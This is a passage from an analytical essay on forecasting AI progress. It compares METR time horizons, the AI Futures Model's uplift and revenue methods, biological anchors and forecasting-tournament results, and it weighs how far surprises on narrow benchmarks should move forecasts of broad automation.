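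The choice of measure also affects whether progress appears to be speeding up. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but that ECI had not sped up comparably. A forecaster who extrapolated loss would expect a much sharper change in 2026 than one who extrapolated benchmark scores.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses benchmark results to forecast when AI will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines the intermediate milestones mostly by what a company would be willing to give up.

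| Milestone | Reached when | Latest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 in April; the group's dates moved slightly earlier in August |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Probably in 2027 |
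| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

Effective compute, the combination of computing power and better algorithms, links the model's stages. In the original version, forecasters estimated the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculated how much effective compute would be needed to reach it. The model then simulated how fast effective compute would grow, given trends in chips, research staff and AI's contribution to research. Once AI has automated coding, further gains depend on its "research taste," or skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better AI speeds up research, which raises effective compute and improves AI further.

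Nobody can measure effective compute directly. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by *k* for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, with *k* ranging from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families of Meta's Llama models. A year of progress raises capability by 0.55 units, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.55/*k*). This multiplier is 16 with the highest *k* and 98 with the lowest.

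The time-horizon requirement is also a judgment. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, lowering the requirement brings the forecast date forward by about six months. His April revision therefore came partly from a new view of what the milestone requires and partly from faster measured progress.

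His median of mid-2028 was also earlier than a steady trend would give. The best 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, which at 4 months each would take until the fall of 2029. To reach it by mid-2028, the doublings would have to get faster.

### Why the model added uplift and revenue

That acceleration was one of the model's weak points. Lifland and colleagues explained in August that people disagree strongly about how much the time-horizon trend should accelerate, and that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, one based on developer uplift and the other on company revenue. Each forecaster chooses how much weight to give each of the three methods.

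Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. In the simplest version, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every *d* months, and the wait for an Automated Coder is

*d* × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

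| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32, as in the full model's median case | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2, the upper figure in a METR study | 33 months | May 2029 |
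| Current uplift is 1.04, the lower figure in that study | 44 months | April 2030 |

Raising the required uplift by more than half delays the forecast date by only four months, so the definition of the milestone matters much less than it did with time horizons. But the date now depends heavily on the current uplift, for which the evidence conflicts. Varying that input alone across the table's range moves the date by more than two and a half years. METR thought its own estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees may have overestimated their uplift.

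The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, to a guess at what such a company would earn when it had just achieved an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers. Kokotajlo noticed that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he supplied the inputs for all of them, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The group admits that existing views may have influenced its choices, although its members tried to make those choices before looking at the results.

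Since the August update, all members have also assumed that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already been doing so, although the model's documentation suggested that they were allowing for deliberate slowdowns. The members' dates should therefore be earlier than those of a forecaster who agrees with them on every technical question but expects governments to intervene.

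### How one report moved the forecasts

The group's move toward 2027 followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). In the August version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

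This contradicted an assumption the AI Futures Project had changed a year earlier. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

In response, Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

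| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The target and the forecasters are the same in every row, so the spread of about 16 months comes from the methods and their inputs. The earliest date has the weakest basis. It relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and on treating 1.7 as a precise measurement. When the group also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predictions became later. Lifland and colleagues call their search for what went wrong in the model highly preliminary.

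The methods are also not fully independent, because several use evidence from Anthropic. METR's estimate depends partly on benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes it as about twice as much progress on the ECI since October 2025 as in earlier periods. Changes of pace are hard to detect from such scores. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports the conclusion.

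### Objections and replies

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he at first endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions people drew from them. One of his objections is that METR's report covers the automation of AI research and does not address whether an AI that excels at research would soon outperform experts in every other field. People who expect slow progress often think this later step will take a long time, for example because AI needs data from outside AI research, and METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds.

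Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, by contrast expects broader abilities to follow quickly after a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company could use it to build better AI. His argument doesn't rule out delays while the new researcher waits for data or real-world trials. He is more cautious than the AI Futures Project about reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher in the first place, and puts the chance of one in 2027 a little below 50%.

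Tadepalli's other main objection is that the 1.7 speedup is probably too high. Part of it may come from Anthropic giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, as any company would if AI made them more productive. He calculates that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift.

He also distrusts the speedups that staff report from using AI. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speedup reached 12 times in October. He argues that even a speedup of 7 times would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. He appears to treat making everyone 7 times faster as equivalent to having 49 (7²) times as many people. OpenAI gave its researchers a similar choice, and they estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead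 of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speedup of only about 1.3 times (√(1/0.6)). Tadepalli calculates that a labor speedup of this size would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster, though he thinks the true effect is larger.

The OpenAI question deserves particular weight because it measures progress in the same terms that define an Automated Coder, by how many people a company would give up to keep its AI. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing new AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so the 40% understates what they would sacrifice to avoid losing AI altogether.

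Lifland and colleagues had already accepted that self-reports may be too high, and only some of their methods use them. METR also saw confidential evidence and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about polls but a weaker one to the point about computing power, because Tadepalli says METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments.

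The group's members also don't fully trust their own model. In August, for instance, Halstead's version put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 70%, and he lowered this to 60% to allow for whatever the model had missed. Three months later, the evidence pointed to faster progress than they had expected. Allowing for unknown errors makes a forecast less confident, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too early or too late.

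### Biological anchors with different inputs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model can be used to compare how a model's inputs and its definition of transformative AI affect its forecast. It defines transformative AI as software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. The model uses brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such software, then projects hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when a developer could afford that much.

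The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters about some of these inputs. Hadshar reports the results of replacing Cotra's answers with the superforecasters' answers while keeping the estimate of required compute the same.

| Chance that the required compute is affordable | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Cotra's 2020 inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| With the superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |

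Both rows use the same definition of transformative AI, but the chance of reaching it by 2050 is less than half as high with the superforecasters' inputs as with Cotra's. Linear interpolation between the published points gives a median of about 2056 with Cotra's inputs and 2087 with the superforecasters'. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the definition and on how much computing power transformative AI needs, but still publish dates about 30 years apart.

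Changing the definition affects the figures for 2070 even more. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model produces a 35% chance of transformative AI by then. In the tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 3.8% chance to the version defined by 15% growth, and 13% to full substitution for labor. About 30 people supplied the inputs and 78 answered the follow-up, but this difference in respondents is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

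The model's output also isn't the superforecasters' own forecast. They never endorsed Cotra's estimate of the computing power required, and being able to afford a training run doesn't mean that AI has transformed the world. Cotra expected her model to give too high a probability in the first few years, when data or testing might delay AI, and too low a probability in the long run, when researchers might have found a different approach.

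These models are very sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. Over six years, a sixfold annual fall would make each unit of computing power about 47,000 times as effective, and a fiftyfold fall would make it about 16 billion times as effective. Raw computing power has also become a poor guide to capability. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

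### From more code to more software

All these models assume that gains on a narrow measure carry over to something broader. Software is a good place to test this assumption because AI is strongest there and researchers can count both the code and the finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not kept pace.

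One likely cause is that people still have to check the code. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report on a study in which human review used up the efficiency gains from coding agents. Output grew without a matching increase in finished software.

How far this limits future gains depends on the model used to extrapolate it. Suppose coding activity rose by the full 180%, to 2.8 times its old level, and releases rose to 1.3 times theirs. If each doubling of coding activity always adds the same percentage to releases, that percentage is 19%. If coding is instead a fixed part of the work behind a release, and everything else takes as long as before, coding would have to be about 36% of that work.

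| Coding activity | Releases, if each doubling adds 19% | Releases, if coding is 36% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 1.55 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.56 times |

Both assumptions fit the observed figures exactly, but releases can double under only one of them. Neither accounts for AI also taking over review, which would raise the limit. A forecaster who expects AI to automate each remaining step in turn can therefore accept the 30% figure and still predict rapid growth, while one who expects review to stay human will predict very little growth. The same problem arises in the AI Futures Model, because faster coding inside AI companies helps only as far as experiments and research judgment can keep up.

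Tests built from paid work are meant to measure the broader ability directly, but their results can also differ. OpenAI's GDPval, launched in September 2025, uses tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations, and other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the human on just under half of the tasks. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them.

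AI models have improved greatly since those launches, so neither score describes current AI. But the tests came out only a month apart, so most of the difference between their scores must come from their tasks. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and require a single piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve video, 3D design or architecture, and one missing or broken file can spoil the whole delivery. A forecasting model based on the assumption that remote work will be automated when scores reach 50% would have given a date almost immediately after launch using GDPval, and one far in the future using the Remote Labor Index.

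## What the outcomes of narrow forecasts show about broad ones

Nobody can yet score a forecast of full automation or explosive growth, because neither has happened and most of the forecast dates are decades away. Many narrow forecasts by the same groups can be scored, and AI has progressed faster than many of them predicted. This could mean that forecasters underestimate AI progress in general, and their broad dates are also too late. It could also mean that the tests were easier for AI than forecasters thought, in which case the broad dates need not change much.

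### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the most useful sources, because the same superforecasters and experts answered both narrow and broad questions in 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Three of them were about AI's scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

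| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, so multiplying those ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI, overstates the evidence. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and one surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected, could explain all four results. In that case, the four results together favor the experts' view by little more than a single result would, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

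The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they are optimistic about technology in general.

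Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants did much better than members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. Extending the trend is useful for forecasting a benchmark score but less useful for forecasting full automation, which has no agreed series of measurements to extend.

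The Institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was correlated with their views about long-run risks, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the results give no reason to trust the more worried participants over the less worried ones, or the reverse. A link may still exist, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which do little to separate good forecasters from average ones. The check also didn't test whether the more accurate forecasters expected AGI earlier.

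### A mathematical problem solved 24 years early

In the fall of 2023, AI researchers in the ESPAI survey expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof solved one of the seven prize problems in September 2026, and AI-assisted work proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

A median of 27 years still leaves some chance of an early solution. If a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening each year until it does, a 50% chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within three. The outcome was therefore a serious surprise, comparable to the one in the tournament.

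The order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks is more informative than the size of the error. They put this problem last among the survey's 39 tasks, ten years after wiring a new house, yet electricians still wire new houses. If researchers had been wrong only about speed, and everything was happening nine times as fast as they expected, AI would have been able to wire a house by the fall of 2025. High-level machine intelligence, which they put 24 years away, would have arrived in mid-2026, and machines would then do every task better and more cheaply than people. But in Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard for an employee.

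So whatever made the proofs arrive early did not bring everything else forward by the same factor. Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check a formal proof. A reader who shortens the forecast time to HLMI or full automation in proportion to the error on the prize problems assumes that all work can be checked this way.

### Time horizons at the end of 2026

LEAP's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed, so most of the growth experts expected over eight months had already happened.

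Newer figures are harder to interpret. If the work week that Faisal reports is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon can't be calculated from it alone, because the gap between the two varies from model to model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for several recent models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
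| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

With these ratios, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 to 7.5 hours. If May's 3.1 hours doubled every 3.6 months, the latest pace, it would reach about 10.6 hours by METR's November update. Naam reconstructs a figure of 26.7 hours for September 1 from scores on a capabilities index, an extrapolation he presents in order to criticize it.

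All of these estimates are above 3.4 hours, so the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 was almost certainly too low. Some estimates are above eight hours and others are below, so it is not clear whether AI has passed that mark. If it passes eight hours by early 2027, it will be about three years ahead of the experts' median forecast of 2030 and about a year ahead of the superforecasters' median of 2028.

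Part of the difficulty comes from how METR calculates time horizons. It fits each model's success curve with only two parameters, so the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent estimates. If a model gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, its curve can flatten, which may even lower its 80% horizon. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. Opus 4.6 would therefore have surprised someone who had forecast the 50% horizon far more than someone who had forecast the 80% horizon.

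The outcome also depends on which models METR tests and when it publishes the results. METR warns that its published figures are not a complete record of the most capable models, and that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it. Its list of models without a measured horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The jump during the LEAP survey therefore partly reflected METR's publication timing, as well as how fast AI was improving.

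Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is a milder miss. If the work-week figure refers to 50% success, then in November the result was already at her 80th percentile, 40 hours. Results should exceed even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI beat forecasts on the prize problems and the Olympiad, but some prominent forecasts were too aggressive. Models failed to reach the SWE-bench score forecast for August 2025. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, the *AI 2027* scenario also included a curve on which the 80% time horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes. Even Claude Mythos Preview fell short of four hours the following May, so the curve was at least four months too early.

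ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes another fast scenario that didn't happen. There had been reasonably good arguments, he thought, that larger training runs and more reinforcement learning could bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run figure of around 210, but without any very large jump. The 50% horizon passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, about six months after the date in the fast scenario.

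Progress that year was thus faster than expected for people who had extended the long-run trend, and slower than expected for people who had predicted a sharp upward bend. A fair record has to include both kinds of forecast, and they should be chosen before the outcomes are known. Someone who starts with the news and looks for old forecasts that it contradicts will mostly find underestimates, because journalists rarely report that AI still hasn't done something.

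Long-range forecasts add a bias that even someone who collects forecasts carefully can miss. Researchers in 2023 might have predicted that AI would reach a milestone in 2050. If AI reaches it in 2026, the error is visible immediately, but if AI won't reach it until 2080, nobody can be sure of the error until after 2050. So in 2026, every known error in a forecast for 2050 is an underestimate of AI progress.

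Suppose a perfectly calibrated group forecasts 100 milestones, giving each a 10% chance of happening within three years and a median date decades away. After three years, about ten will have happened, and each will look like an error of decades. Testing the group's forecasts requires counting all 100 milestones. Ten early arrivals would match the forecasts, while 30 would show that the group had underestimated progress. ESPAI's forecasts can be tested this way because respondents gave whole probability curves for 39 tasks. A count of all 39 would be much stronger evidence than one solved problem from the list.

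This bias doesn't account for the tournament's results, because the Institute reported on all the questions that had resolved by then, and forecasters had underestimated AI on each of the four benchmark and Olympiad questions. LEAP's time-horizon question also had a fixed date. Forecasters do tend to underestimate AI's progress on tests, but a list of the most spectacular cases makes this tendency look larger and more uniform than it is.

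### Should the broad dates move?

One argument for moving the dates in broad forecasts earlier is that narrow and broad progress share causes. The same chips, training methods and research staff improve models at both tests and ordinary work. A forecaster who underestimated how much these would improve models at mathematics has probably underestimated their effect elsewhere too, especially if she based all her forecasts on the same assumptions about AI progress. If her errors keep going in one direction, she should correct for that in her next forecast.

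Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a strong update of this kind, but he bases it on METR's evidence about faster research at Anthropic rather than on missed benchmark forecasts. AI was already better at AI research than he had realized, and it was improving faster. Both findings brought forward his date for full automation of that research.

He updated less on whether automated research would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because that question is further from the evidence. The acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI provides more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. But extra labor may help less once researchers run short of computing power for experiments. He argues that a roughly twofold speedup without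 such a shortage is evidence against the strictest version of that worry, but not against a shortage later.

The argument for keeping broad forecast dates unchanged is that when a model passes a benchmark sooner than expected, this may show only that the benchmark required less general ability than forecasters thought. Benchmarks favor checkable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. METR's results give this argument some support. Its original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

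Average success can also hide tasks that a model always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A target like HLMI, which requires success on every task, depends on progress on the third that GPT-5 always failed. Faster progress on the other two thirds could raise the time horizon considerably without bringing HLMI any closer.

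But this argument rarely justifies keeping exactly the same date. A forecaster might have thought that a broad milestone was ten doublings of the time horizon away, at seven months each, and then learned that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. She may also accept Naam's estimate that horizons on real work at OpenAI are 33 times shorter than METR-style estimates, which adds about five doublings.

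| What she believes | Doublings left | Months for each | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original view | 10 | 7 | 70 months |
| Tests are improving faster, and real work keeps up | 10 | 3.6 | 36 months |
| Real work is 33 times behind but improving as fast as tests | 15 | 3.6 | 54 months |
| Real work is 33 times behind and improving at the old pace | 15 | 7 | 105 months |

If the gap between tests and real work is large but constant, it cancels only about half of the effect of faster progress, and her date still moves 16 months earlier. To keep her original date at the new pace, she would have to decide that the milestone needs a horizon about 700 times longer than she had thought. But if real work is both far behind and improving at the old pace, her date should move almost three years later, so what she learns about real work could outweigh every surprise on the tests.

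LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly over nine months, although the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level of impact rose from 38% to 53%. These Forecasting Research Institute figures don't show why people changed their minds, but the panelists evidently didn't see the year's benchmark results as a reason to make large changes to their forecasts of AI's impact.

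### Evidence that could settle it

Further surprises on benchmarks will do little to settle the question. In the simplified example below, a forecaster considers three possibilities.

| | Starting probability | Chance that AI beats the forecast on a given benchmark | Chance of a broad milestone by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is slow everywhere | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Progress is fast everywhere | 25% | 80% | 80% |
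| Progress is fast only on tests | 25% | 80% | 10% |

She begins with a 27.5% chance of the broad milestone by 2040. After AI beats the forecast on one benchmark, Bayes' rule raises this to 43%. A second such result raises it only to 45%, and further ones can't raise it above that. The first result nearly rules out slow progress everywhere, but the other two possibilities predict the same benchmark results, so she can't use them to tell which possibility is right.

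A test of messy work could help distinguish fast progress everywhere from fast progress only on tests. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of doing well on it in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. A good result would raise her forecast for the broad milestone from 45% to 66%, and a bad one would lower it to 24%. Either result would change her forecast more than any number of additional benchmark results would.

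Early results of this kind are mixed. In METR's November update, models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar." METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, told *MIT Technology Review* that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

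Company data could be more decisive because it can show a rate of change. Naam estimates that the time horizon on real work, at 80% success, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He finds that the gap between real work and the benchmark-based estimates has roughly tripled since June. If the gap keeps growing this way, benchmark results will become less informative about real work, and the last row of the forecaster's table will be the most accurate.

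The gap may not be growing so fast. On METR's own trend, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows about 2.6-fold in five months. For the gap to triple in that time while the horizon on real work also grew, the benchmark estimates must have risen faster than that trend. Naam derived these estimates from index scores, so some of the widening probably comes from that conversion.

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports. This suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, which is roughly 15 times shorter than a work week instead of 33 times. Naam lists, among the responses to his article, the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach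 80% success. A company could correct for this by having skilled employees attempt a random sample of the same tasks, and it could repeat the exercise with new models every few months. If the AI's horizon on that sample doubled as quickly as the horizon METR measures, the case for earlier dates in broad forecasts would be much stronger.

The tournament will provide a slower check in 2030, when its questions about labor force participation in rich countries and software's share of US output resolve. These measure economic effects directly, although many things besides AI influence them. On its question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a yes would be much stronger evidence than a no. AI experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would favor the experts' view by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.
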